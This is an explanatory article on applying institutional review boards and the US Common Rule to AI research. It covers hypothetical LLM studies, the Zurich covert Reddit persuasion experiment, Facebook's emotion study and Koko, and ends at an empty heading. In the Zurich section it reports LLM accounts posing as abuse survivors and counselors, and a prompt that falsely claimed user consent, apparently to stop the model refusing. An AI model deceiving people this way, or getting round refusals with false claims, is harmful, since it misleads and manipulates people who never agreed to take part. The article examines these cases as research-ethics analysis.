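# Institutional review boards as a model for overseeing AI experiments and research

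## Which AI studies must go before a review board

An institutional review board (IRB), usually called a research ethics committee outside the United States, is a committee that approves, changes or rejects research on people before it begins. American universities and hospitals have run IRBs for about half a century, mostly to review medical trials, psychology experiments and surveys. They now also review some AI research. Psychologists study how volunteers converse with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which learns from text and produces it. Hospitals train models on patients' records. Technology companies test changes on their users too, but usually without a board's review. Some writers want similar boards for AI research that could harm people who aren't taking part in it. How well the IRB serves as a model for overseeing AI research depends partly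 on which studies must go before one under the current rules, which were written before LLM chatbots existed.

### Where the rules came from

From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to observe the course of the untreated disease. Doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. The study stopped only after Jean Heller of the Associated Press exposed it in July 1972.

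Congress responded with the National Research Act, which became law on July 12, 1974 and created a national commission to work out the ethics of research on people. That year the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published the first federal regulations on the subject, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). The commission's best-known work, the Belmont Report of 1979, sets out three principles (*Read the Belmont Report*, on the website of the successor department, Health and Human Services).

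Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves, which in research usually means letting them volunteer with adequate information. It also means protecting those who cannot fully decide, such as young children. The commission used prisoners to show how these duties can conflict, because barring them from volunteering overrides their choice, but prison conditions may pressure them to volunteer. The commission defined beneficence as an obligation to do no harm, and to maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets its benefits. The Tuskegee study violated all three principles, and it was unjust because poor Black men carried the whole burden of research on a disease that anyone could catch.

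In 1991, 15 federal departments and agencies adopted a shared regulation, called the Common Rule for that reason, for the research on people that they conduct or support. The government asked for comments on a revision in July 2011, published a proposal in September 2015 and did not issue the final text until January 2017. HHS gives January 21, 2019 as the general compliance date. An update from HHS (2024) made no substantive amendments, and the text in force in June 2026 was still essentially the one from 2017.

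*Protection of Human Subjects*, in the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), also sets rules for who sits on a board. A board must have at least five members with varied backgrounds, including at least one who works mainly in science, one who works mainly outside it, and one with no tie to the institution, directly or through close family. Members with a conflict of interest may take part in a review only to answer questions. A board that lacks expertise may invite specialists, who advise but cannot vote.

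### The coverage test

Whether a study needs approval under the federal rules depends on the answers to a series of questions. The *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), from the Multi-Regional Clinical Trials (MRCT) Center, a research-ethics group, includes a decision tree for this step. In outline, the questions are as follows.

1. Is it research? The Common Rule defines research as "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A hospital that checks whether an AI scheduling tool shortens its own waiting lists is probably just managing itself. If the same staff measure the same tool to learn whether such tools work in hospitals generally, they are doing research. Where the two mix, the Belmont Report's general rule is that any element of research sends the activity to review. The regulation expressly leaves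 out journalism, public health surveillance, criminal investigation and authorized intelligence or defense operations.
2. Is there a human subject? This means "a living individual about whom an investigator" conducting research does one of two things. The investigator may obtain information or biological samples "through intervention or interaction with the individual" and then use them. Or the investigator "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information" or identifiable samples, with no contact at all. Information is identifiable if the investigator knows or could readily find out whose it is.
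3. Does a federal agency stand behind the study? The Common Rule reaches research that an agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, provided that the agency has adopted the rule. Coverage therefore grows agency by agency: AmeriCorps (2024), the federal volunteering agency, wrote the rule into its own regulations only in October 2024. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate regulations for clinical investigations of the products it oversees, whoever pays for them, and some diagnostic AI software is such a product.
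4. Does an exemption apply? The Common Rule has eight. The ones that matter most for AI cover ordinary classroom practice, surveys and interviews, brief harmless experiments on consenting adults, and the reuse of existing data. Some of them still require a board to check the privacy arrangements, which the regulation calls limited IRB review. The FDA keeps its own, much shorter list.

A federally funded trial of an AI medical device can fall under both the Common Rule and the FDA's human-subjects regulations. The Congressional Research Service notes in *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) that the FDA proposed in September 2022 to bring its regulations closer to the Common Rule but has not finalized the change.

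### Four AI studies

Suppose that a federal grant pays for each of the following studies, so that the third question answers itself.

In the first, adults argue about tax policy with an LLM, and the researchers measure whether their opinions change. The participants are human subjects because they are living people and the researchers collect information about them through an intervention. Intervention includes "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment" for research purposes, so it doesn't matter that software does the talking. The study may still qualify for the exemption for "benign behavioral interventions". The adults must agree beforehand, and the intervention must be brief, painless and harmless, with no significant lasting effect likely and no reason to expect offense or embarrassment. In addition, either nobody can readily trace the answers to a person, or disclosure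 would do the person no damage, or a board conducts a limited review. The regulation's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles under noise. A ten-minute chat about taxes could plausibly qualify too, but six weeks with a companion chatbot could not.

Researchers who pass an LLM off as a human lose the exemption unless participants agreed in advance that they might be misled about the study. An experiment that releases LLM accounts into an online forum without users' agreement never qualifies, so a board must review it and decide whether it can waive consent.

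It is also harder to promise that a study is "harmless" when an AI's replies are unscripted. In *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, Huang (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that offers participants unscripted advice about a cancer diagnosis, where an invented answer becomes a safety problem. Huang recommends that boards consult an AI expert whenever participants talk directly with a generative system that has no fixed script, though the board still makes the decision. The slides present Huang's view as a reviewer for Emory University's board, not Emory policy.

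AI developers pay large numbers of people to rate or correct a model's answers. The definition of a human subject requires information *about* the individual, and on an ordinary reading, a rater who marks an answer as wrong supplies information about the model. But raters become subjects once the researchers analyze how their age or politics shapes their marks, even though the people, the task and the interface may be the same.

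In the second study, a team trains a model on medical records that someone else has already stripped of names and other identifiers. The team has no contact with patients, and if it cannot readily tell who they are, the study has no human subjects and the Common Rule does not apply. A team that receives identifiable records and strips them itself does have human subjects, because it has obtained identifiable information. It can still claim an exemption if it keeps only unidentifiable data, does not contact the patients and does not try to re-identify them.

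Universities no longer agree on whether AI research on de-identified data can go without review. On August 29, 2025, the University of Washington issued guidance that requires review for some of this research that did not need it before. The university revised its interpretation of "human subject" because AI may re-identify people in data that once seemed safe. The guidance applies only to studies that School of Medicine researchers lead and that use the university's medical patients or data. Huang is less concerned, and says that retrospective analysis of de-identified data with a fixed model usually needs no AI expert, and that mistakes by such a model that never reach a patient are mainly a scientific problem. But Huang does want the de-identification to be credible, and warns researchers to expect questions about MRI images, ZIP codes and data de-identified by an AI system. A head scan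 can show the outline of a face, so removing the name from the file may not be enough. Both positions depend on how easily someone could undo the de-identification, but the university responds by requiring review of more studies, while Huang would question the researchers about it.

The third study uses records that still identify people. In Huang's example, a team fine-tunes (further trains) an LLM on local clinical notes to predict the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Every living patient in the notes is a human subject, even if the team never meets them. Exemptions may still take the study out of the Common Rule. One covers identifiable information that is publicly available. Another covers health information whose use for research already falls under the privacy rule of HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. But HIPAA generally requires each patient's authorization unless an IRB or a similar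 privacy board waives it, so a study exempt from the Common Rule can still come before the same IRB on a narrower question about privacy. A third possibility is broad consent, in which people agree in advance to future research of a general kind and a board confirms that the new study fits what they agreed to.

When a board does review such a study, training raises a problem that ordinary records studies don't have. A trained model may retain and later reveal pieces of the notes. If a patient withdraws after training, the team can delete the notes, but that does not remove their influence from the model. Huang advises explaining this limit in the consent form and not promising retraining unless it is feasible. The University of Washington likewise expects consent forms to describe the limits on removing someone's data from a model. The university also splits the development of a medical AI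 system into discovery, translation and deployment, and its board reviews one stage at a time. The first two stages must not affect anyone's care and usually qualify for a quicker review, which one experienced member can carry out. Deployment is more likely to go to the full board.

The fourth study has no participants in the usual sense. Researchers prompt an LLM to answer a survey as if it were a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio, repeat this for a few thousand invented people, and use the output as a cheap substitute for a poll. Under the current regulation, a human subject must be a living individual. Neither the invented nurse nor the model qualifies, so the study has no human subject, however sensitive the questions or unpleasant the scenario. A simulation of a dead person is excluded for the same reason, though private letters used to build it may contain identifiable information about living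 relatives.

That changes when the simulated people are based on real ones. Say a team interviews a thousand volunteers about their lives for two hours each, gives each transcript to an LLM, and has the model answer new questions as that volunteer would. The interviews are interactions with living people, so the volunteers are human subjects. The exemption for interviews might cover that part of the work, if disclosing the answers could not damage anyone or if a board checks the privacy arrangements. It fits the rest less well, because it is for research that *only* involves a few listed kinds of interaction, and this team also produces statements on subjects the volunteer may never have discussed, such as drug use or how they would vote. The definition of a human subject also covers people about whom an investigator "generates" identifiable private information. The regulation does not settle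 whether a prediction about a real person is information about that person, and a wrong prediction could embarrass someone as much as a right one. Removing the names gives limited protection, since two hours of life history will identify many people without one.

A second team that reuses the transcripts also needs an exemption or board review if it can readily tell who the volunteers are, even if it never meets them. The private information in the transcripts makes the volunteers that team's human subjects too. It would be sensible for the first team to tell volunteers before the interview that it will build a simulation of them, who may question the simulation, and what will happen to it if they withdraw.

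### Research that no federal rule reaches

Federal law does not require a company to submit an experiment on chatbot users to a review board if the company pays for it and no FDA-regulated product is involved. This is true even if a university would need a board's approval to run the same experiment. Facebook's study of emotion in users' news feeds, published in 2014, and the test of AI-written support messages that the mental-health service Koko disclosed in 2023 both fell into this gap.

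The gap exists because the Common Rule applies only to research with federal funding or some other federal connection. Institutions that take federal research money promise in writing, in a document called an assurance, to follow the rule, and agencies may fund covered research only if the institution has made this promise. Department heads can extend the rule to other activities, but only those their department already conducts, supports or regulates. Covering private research would generally require new legislation.

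Some institutions review studies voluntarily. Many universities apply the same review to all their research on people, whoever funds it, and a company can set up its own board or hire an outside one. An institution can usually drop a voluntary review or define it to suit itself.

States can go further, because the Common Rule leaves in place any state law that gives subjects additional protection. A 2002 Maryland statute requires anyone who conducts research on a human subject in the state to follow the federal regulations, regardless of who funds the research. This could matter a good deal for online experiments, since a company with users across the country almost certainly has some in Maryland, although it is less clear that an experiment run from California counts as research in Maryland. The statute also adopts the federal standard, including its limits. A company can still argue that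 it was improving a product and not seeking generalizable knowledge, and a study on properly de-identified data still has no human subjects.

### Re-identification and a smaller federal office

The distinction between identifiable and non-identifiable data matters most for AI, and it is also the least stable. In its brief for Congress on the Common Rule, updated in April 2026, the Congressional Research Service asks whether the rule protects people well enough when researchers reuse identifiable private information to develop AI, and whether the rule should apply to such work at all. It also reports that some commentators worry AI is making it easier to identify people from data that counts as non-identifiable. It takes no position on either point.

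The agencies could respond without rewriting the rule. The 2017 text requires them to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" with experts in data matching, within a year and at least every four years after that. They may then change their interpretation through guidance. They must also assess which technologies produce identifiable information and publish a list of those technologies.

Few people are now left to do much of this work. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) is the part of HHS that issues guidance on the rule and oversees compliance in HHS-supported research. An expert committee had advised OHRP since 2003, and the committee's recent work included advice on AI in research on people, according to *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* (Bourque and Hesse, 2025). HHS terminated the committee effective March 31, 2025. The advocacy group Public Citizen put OHRP's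 staff that year at about 10, compared with about 40 at full strength. OHRP's director, Molly Klote, lost the post in July 2025 after six months in the job. Klote had just arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for a staff member to study provisions of the revised Common Rule, according to *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025).

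The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) is still operating, and its *April/May Newsletter* (2026) covers training, incident reporting and a new, shorter form for the assurances that institutions file. None of the headline items concerns AI. Until federal guidance on re-identification arrives, each university has to decide for itself when a medical record stripped of identifiers still counts as identifiable. The same dataset can therefore need a board's approval at one university but not at another.

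## How a board judges an AI experiment on people

When a study needs approval, an IRB checks the researchers' written plan, or protocol, against a fixed list of requirements, and the study must meet every one that applies. The list in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) is the same for a drug trial and a chatbot experiment. A slightly condensed version follows.

1. The researchers keep risks to subjects as low as a sound design allows. A badly designed study can fail here, because it exposes people to risk and teaches nobody anything.
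2. The remaining risks are reasonable given any benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge. The board should not count the long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy, as risks of the research.
3. The selection of subjects is equitable. Boards take particular care over people who are easy to pressure, such as children and prisoners.
4. The researchers will obtain informed consent and document it, unless the board waives either step.
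5. Where appropriate, they will monitor the data as it comes in to keep subjects safe.
6. Where appropriate, they will protect subjects' privacy and keep the data confidential.
7. If some subjects are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, the study includes extra safeguards for them.

A board that reviews an AI persuasion experiment can consider the distress the experiment might cause a participant, but not the chance that a propagandist will later copy the method.

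The board can approve the study, require changes or reject it. If it rejects the study, it must give written reasons and let the researchers respond. University officials may block a study that the board approved, but they cannot approve one it hasn't approved. Once the study is approved, the researchers may not change their procedures without the board's approval, except to remove an immediate hazard. The board can suspend a study that breaks the board's terms or causes unexpected serious harm.

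### When researchers may leave out consent

Normally researchers must explain the purpose of a study, its procedures and its foreseeable risks before anyone takes part. That is awkward in research on persuasion, because people who know that someone is trying to change their minds may be on their guard. A board can waive consent, or let researchers leave some of the usual information out, but only if it finds and documents that:

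- the study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning that the likelihood and severity of harm or discomfort are no greater than in daily life or routine examinations;
- the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver;
- if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably use it in a form that hides people's identities;
- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare; and
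- whenever appropriate, the researchers will give subjects more information afterwards, which is called debriefing.

The board cannot trade these conditions against each other. However important the results might be, they don't make up for more than minimal risk.

Researchers can also deceive people without a waiver, under the exemption for brief and harmless experiments, if participants have agreed in advance to be misled. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes an experiment that could qualify. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to a person, but an LLM wrote all the replies. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

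### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran LLM-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". The researchers, who kept their names off their draft, set out the design and results in *Can AI Change Your View?*

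The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received another LLM's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the researchers used a model they had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and an LLM judge picked one in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner between ten minutes and three hours later. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

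| Source of the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLM, generic | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| LLM, personalized | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| LLM, community aligned | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Human commenters | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

The LLMs did three to six times as well as people, but the comparison has weaknesses. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and the researchers dropped those that later disappeared, which left 478. They also did not assign posts at random to human or AI repliers, but took the human figure from other users' direct replies on the forum. The comparison between the generic and personalized conditions is more reliable because it was randomized. The results were almost the same, so profiling people from their posting history brought no measurable gain.

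The accounts also used invented life histories. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, one as a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement, and one as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported these examples and put the number of AI comments at more than 1,700. The prompt for the profiling model also included the false statement that the users "have provided informed consent". The researchers may have added it to stop the model from refusing.

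The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the project in advance. In April 2024 it received an application for four studies on whether AI could reduce polarization in "value-based political discourse", according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Only the Reddit study involved AI bots, Swissinfo reported. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

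Retraction Watch, a site that covers problems in published research, reported that the researchers did not follow the advice. They told neither the users nor the moderators beforehand, although the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university explained that this committee only makes recommendations, which are "not legally binding", and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. Switzerland's Human Research Act requires approval for research on diseases and the human body, but it does not cover a study of online argument. The researchers nevertheless wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study. An American board applying the Common Rule could have withheld approval until they made the changes.

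The method may also have changed after the review. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) said that the committee had authorized "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" without consulting it. The moderators had filed a complaint against the study, so they were not neutral, but their account fits the university's description of the application. They also quoted the researchers as citing a provision for group applications, which lets a team apply before it has fully defined each study. Under the Common Rule, the researchers would have needed the board's approval before such a switch.

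The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. By then the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The university still defended publication, saying that the project "yields important insights" and that its risks were minimal. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university said it would investigate the incidents and review how it had assessed the project. The committee said it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

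### The study under the American criteria

The Common Rule did not apply in Zurich, but the study is a good test of it. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, so the study would have needed a waiver of consent. The first obstacle would have been the requirement that the research pose no more than minimal risk.

The university had some reason to consider the risks minimal, since people go to r/ChangeMyView to hear arguments against their opinions and Reddit users regularly meet strangers who lie about themselves. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, took a stricter view in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*. Hurst pointed out that the AI could have humiliated or distressed someone, and thought that posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, because people don't share traumatic events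 in everyday life. Hurst seems right about the comments on rape and abuse, because some of the people who discuss those subjects have lived through them. Using ordinary online deceit as the standard for minimal risk would also let researchers do more to people on forums where deceit is more common.

The researchers could also have reduced the risk, with little loss to the study, by banning invented experiences, since none of their three conditions depended on a false biography. If they wanted to include such claims because a real manipulator would make them, they should have tested replies with and without them. Checking each comment by hand was a safeguard in principle, but the checks let through the comment written as if by a rape survivor.

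The researchers also did not know whom they were experimenting on. The only age options in the profiling prompt were bands starting at 18 and "unknown", so the researchers could not use it to flag a child. The posts were public, which weakens the privacy objection, but a profile built from 100 scattered comments may contain things the user never chose to state.

The debriefing was also inadequate. Hurst would have required the researchers to explain to participants, as soon as possible, what they had done and why, and to let people withdraw their data. The researchers contacted the moderators instead, and most users presumably learned about the experiment from the moderators' post a month later.

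Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as researchers ask a school's administration before they run a study there. The Common Rule has no such requirement, and its criteria concern risks to individual subjects. But much of the damage here may have been to the forum itself. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, who asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. A board that followed the criteria literally could consider each poster's distress and still overlook the loss of trust among the forum's other readers.

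The study as the researchers ran it would very probably have failed the American test. It would have had a better chance of passing with the moderators' agreement, no false biographies, no profiling and a proper debriefing.

### Would consent have ruined the study?

The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible", and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. In their draft, they added that earlier experiments mostly used paid participants who knew they were being observed, so those results might not carry over to real life.

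This is partly right, since Tomaino's results suggest that labeling each comment as AI would have changed how people responded to it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla 2026), a later experiment, also supports the worry about artificial settings. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers concluded that survey experiments, which assign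 people to openly persuasive conversations, probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to have one in real life.

But the same experiment undermines the claim that only a secret intervention in a public forum could answer the question. It tested covert persuasion over weeks of ordinary chatbot use, with participants assigned to groups. People can agree to use a research chatbot for two months and to learn part of the study's purpose only at the end, without knowing which topic or version they will get. People who agree to this have at least chosen to be in a study, which nobody on r/ChangeMyView did.

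Other designs avoid the forum's users or measure behavior rather than opinions. As the moderators noted, OpenAI tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView. This way, no forum user receives a machine's reply, but researchers must rely on other people's ratings of the arguments and cannot see whether the original poster would have changed their mind. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which LLMs persuaded better than standard campaign advertisements. Yale's human subjects committee classed that work as exempt. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also measured real behavior. In its last study, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

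None of these designs reproduces the experience of an unsuspecting user on a public forum. A board would have to decide how much that realism matters, and whether getting consent was impracticable or just likely to produce refusals. The moderators said they would have declined if the researchers had asked. That would have stopped the experiment, but a likely refusal is a poor reason not to ask. The researchers could have looked for another forum, or asked users to join a pool in which some replies over the next few months might come from an AI. People who join such a pool may differ from those who don't, but researchers accept that limitation in most studies with volunteers.

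Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". That seems too strong in a field that includes Tuskegee, but Fiesler's narrower point, that deceiving people in online communities without consent is not "low risk", is more convincing. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) raised the practical concern that companies have cited past scandals when restricting outside research, while continuing to experiment on their own users. A reckless academic study can therefore make it harder for other academics to check what companies are doing.

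### How consistent and effective are boards?

The Zurich committee identified the main problems but could not require solutions. The power to do so would have helped, though perhaps not with everything, since Hurst admitted that a committee member might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. Boards that can reject studies also disagree with each other, even about protocols that involve no AI.

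For *Human Subjects Review, Personal Values, and the Regulation of Social Science Research* (1985), Ceci, Peters and Plotkin sent university boards invented proposals that treated participants in the same way but differed in how politically sensitive their topics were. Boards rejected the sensitive proposals about twice as often, and the main reason they gave was the possible political impact of the findings, which is close to what the federal criteria tell boards to ignore. AI persuasion is also politically sensitive, so a board could reject a study of it because its members dislike what the study might show.

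*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery, Kowalski and colleagues, 2006) describes what happened when researchers sought approval for a real, low-risk study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs sites. One site exempted it, 10 gave it a quicker review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too risky. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. The government has since required most federally supported studies at several American institutions to use a single board. This spares researchers contradictory decisions but doesn't make the single board's decision more likely to be right.

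Federal inspectors are unlikely to notice a poor board. *Institutional Review Boards* (US Government Accountability Office, 2023) reported that the Office for Human Research Protections oversaw about 2,300 boards and aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, it would need more than 500 years to visit them all. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between fiscal years 2010 and 2021. The report also found that the government had not worked out how to measure whether boards protect people, and recommended that it bring experts together to work this out.

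Some critics think that boards do more harm than good. Simon Whitney, a physician, argues in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) that they delay and burden medical research, and that patients die because treatments arrive later than they could have. People blame a board when a participant is harmed but rarely notice when a patient dies during a delay. The historian Zachary Schrag argues in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that officials imposed rules designed for medicine on interviews and other social research without properly consulting social scientists or showing that such research did enough harm to justify the rules.

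The 2017 revision of the Common Rule partly addressed Schrag's complaint. It excluded oral history from the definition of research and ended automatic yearly reviews for most low-risk studies. Whitney's argument is harder to settle. One can count the lives lost to a delay once a treatment is known to work, but boards have to decide before then. The harms that boards prevent are also invisible, and nobody has measured them. This uncertainty gives some reason to keep review light where the risk is low, but it doesn't show that participants would be safe without review.

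For AI experiments, the timing of a review may matter as much as its length. The World Health Organization reported in 2026 that ethics committees review AI research too early and lack the expertise to judge it. The Zurich researchers applied in April 2024 and later used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which came out between May and July of that year. Even an expert committee could not have examined those models' replies when the application came in. One remedy is to review research in stages, as the University of Washington does for medical AI. Other boards could ask to see sample replies before launch, or review the experiment again once it is under way. They would usually have to make this a condition of approval, because studies with low enough risk to qualify for a waiver of consent often no longer get a yearly review.

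## Experiments that companies run on their own users

In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Most tests concern small details, such as the wording of a button. Because companies pay for the tests themselves, federal law requires almost none of them to be reviewed by an institutional review board. Few people outside the industry thought about this until Facebook published the results of an unusual test.

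### Facebook's emotion study

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. An algorithm already chose which of their friends' posts appeared in the feed. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) studied whether emotions spread between people without meeting face to face.

The researchers ran two experiments side by side. One hid some posts containing a positive word from users' feeds, and the other hid some containing a negative word. Each time a user loaded the feed, each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. The posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. Software counted the emotional words, so no researcher read anyone's posts.

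People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. These effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues argued that such effects still matter on a site of Facebook's size, where even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. They also cited the link between emotions and physical health.

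That argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that the study was harmless. The risk to the average user was surely tiny, but the average is a poor guide to the risk for someone who was already depressed, and the only requirement the paper gives for inclusion is viewing Facebook in English. Facebook accepted users from the age of 13, so the sample may well have included teenagers. However, the study did not measure mood. A post that says "not happy" contains a positive word, and people may match their friends' tone without feeling any different.

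### Why Cornell's board did not review it

Kramer worked at Facebook, Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Guillory was Hancock's graduate student. Cornell's board concluded that it did not need to review the project. In a statement reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, Cornell said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only the results, not the data, and so was not "directly engaged" in research on people.

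Under 2008 guidance from the Office for Human Research Protections, an institution is generally "engaged" in a study if its staff intervene or interact with the subjects, obtain identifiable private information about them, or obtain their consent. Helping to design a study is not on the list. This is sensible, because otherwise a professor who advised a colleague at another institution might need a board's approval.

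Cornell probably applied the rule correctly. The paper credits all three authors with designing the research, although a university spokesperson told The Cornell Daily Sun (2014) that the two Cornell researchers had contributed only to initial discussions and to analyzing the results. On either account, the result is odd: academics can help plan an experiment on hundreds of thousands of people, let a company run it and then publish the findings, without any board having to review what happens to the users.

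The journal's reviewers may not have understood this. Retraction Watch quoted Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, telling Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic that the authors had claimed in their revision letter to have approval from Cornell's board for a "pre-existing dataset". A decision that no review is required is not an approval, and an editor cannot infer from it whether the study was ethical.

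### Terms of service and informed consent

The paper also said that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's data use policy when they signed up. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) quotes the clause, which allowed Facebook to use information "for internal operations, including troubleshooting, data analysis, testing, research and service improvement". Kashmir Hill reported in Forbes in 2014 that Facebook had added the word "research" only in May 2012, four months after the experiment.

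Even with that word, the clause falls well short of informed consent under the Common Rule. It does not mention this study, its purpose or its risks. Users could not refuse the experiment without giving up their accounts, and they did not know when it started, so they could not withdraw from it.

In July 2014 the journal published an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers that stops short of a retraction. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, editor-in-chief Verma wrote that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to do so. The editors had thought it appropriate to publish the paper, but Verma called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's methods might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

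A board's involvement would not necessarily have led to consent. In 2010 James Fowler of the University of California, San Diego asked his university's board to approve an experiment on whether Facebook messages could increase voting. The study eventually covered 61 million people. According to *Experiments in Social Media* (2019), Fowler argued that the risk was minimal, that users already allowed Facebook to run such studies, that asking so many people would be very expensive, and that asking might change how they behaved. The board waived consent. *Experiments in Social Media* accepts only the last argument. It points out that websites get people to agree to cookies with one click, and that changing the outcome of an election is also a risk. Asking with one click would be inexpensive, but the consent might mean little, because hardly anyone reads what they are agreeing to.

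### Koko

Koko is a nonprofit service on which people describe a problem anonymously and other users, who are not therapists, write back. For a few days in October 2022, it let the helpers use GPT-3, an LLM from OpenAI, to draft their replies. Koko's co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter in January 2023 that about 4,000 people had received support this way, in about 30,000 messages. He said recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those that people wrote alone, and response times halved.

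The helpers knew about the AI because they had to choose it, and they could edit or reject each draft. It is less clear what the recipients knew. Morris wrote that the approach stopped working when people learned that a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers took this to mean that Koko had told people only afterwards. Morris later said in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* that "people" referred to Morris and the Koko team. Morris also said that Koko had explained the feature when users joined, and that each message carried a note that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

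If that is accurate, Koko did not hide the AI. But a note attached to a message only notifies the person, after they have already described a crisis and received the reply. They also can't tell from the note whether the helper wrote most of the message or just pressed send. In *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, the ethicist Art Caplan said that people with mental health problems need to give clear consent and that an independent committee should check what they are told.

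Morris also argued that Koko did not need consent. In *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, Edwards reported that Morris said the work "would be exempt" because there was no plan to publish it. Morris told Business Insider that the work was a product feature and that a university study of the same kind would have been exempt.

The second claim looks wrong. The exemption for harmless behavioral experiments covers only adults who agree beforehand, and most users of Koko's services have been adolescents, according to a New Scientist report in the AI Incident Database. Messages to people in distress are also not obviously harmless. The argument about publication is closer to the law, since the Common Rule covers only work designed to produce generalizable knowledge. But it perversely implies that Koko would have had a better legal position if Morris had never told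 anyone what the company learned.

After the criticism, Morris said that Koko's clinical advisory board would discuss guidelines for future work, including approval by an IRB.

### The case for A/B testing

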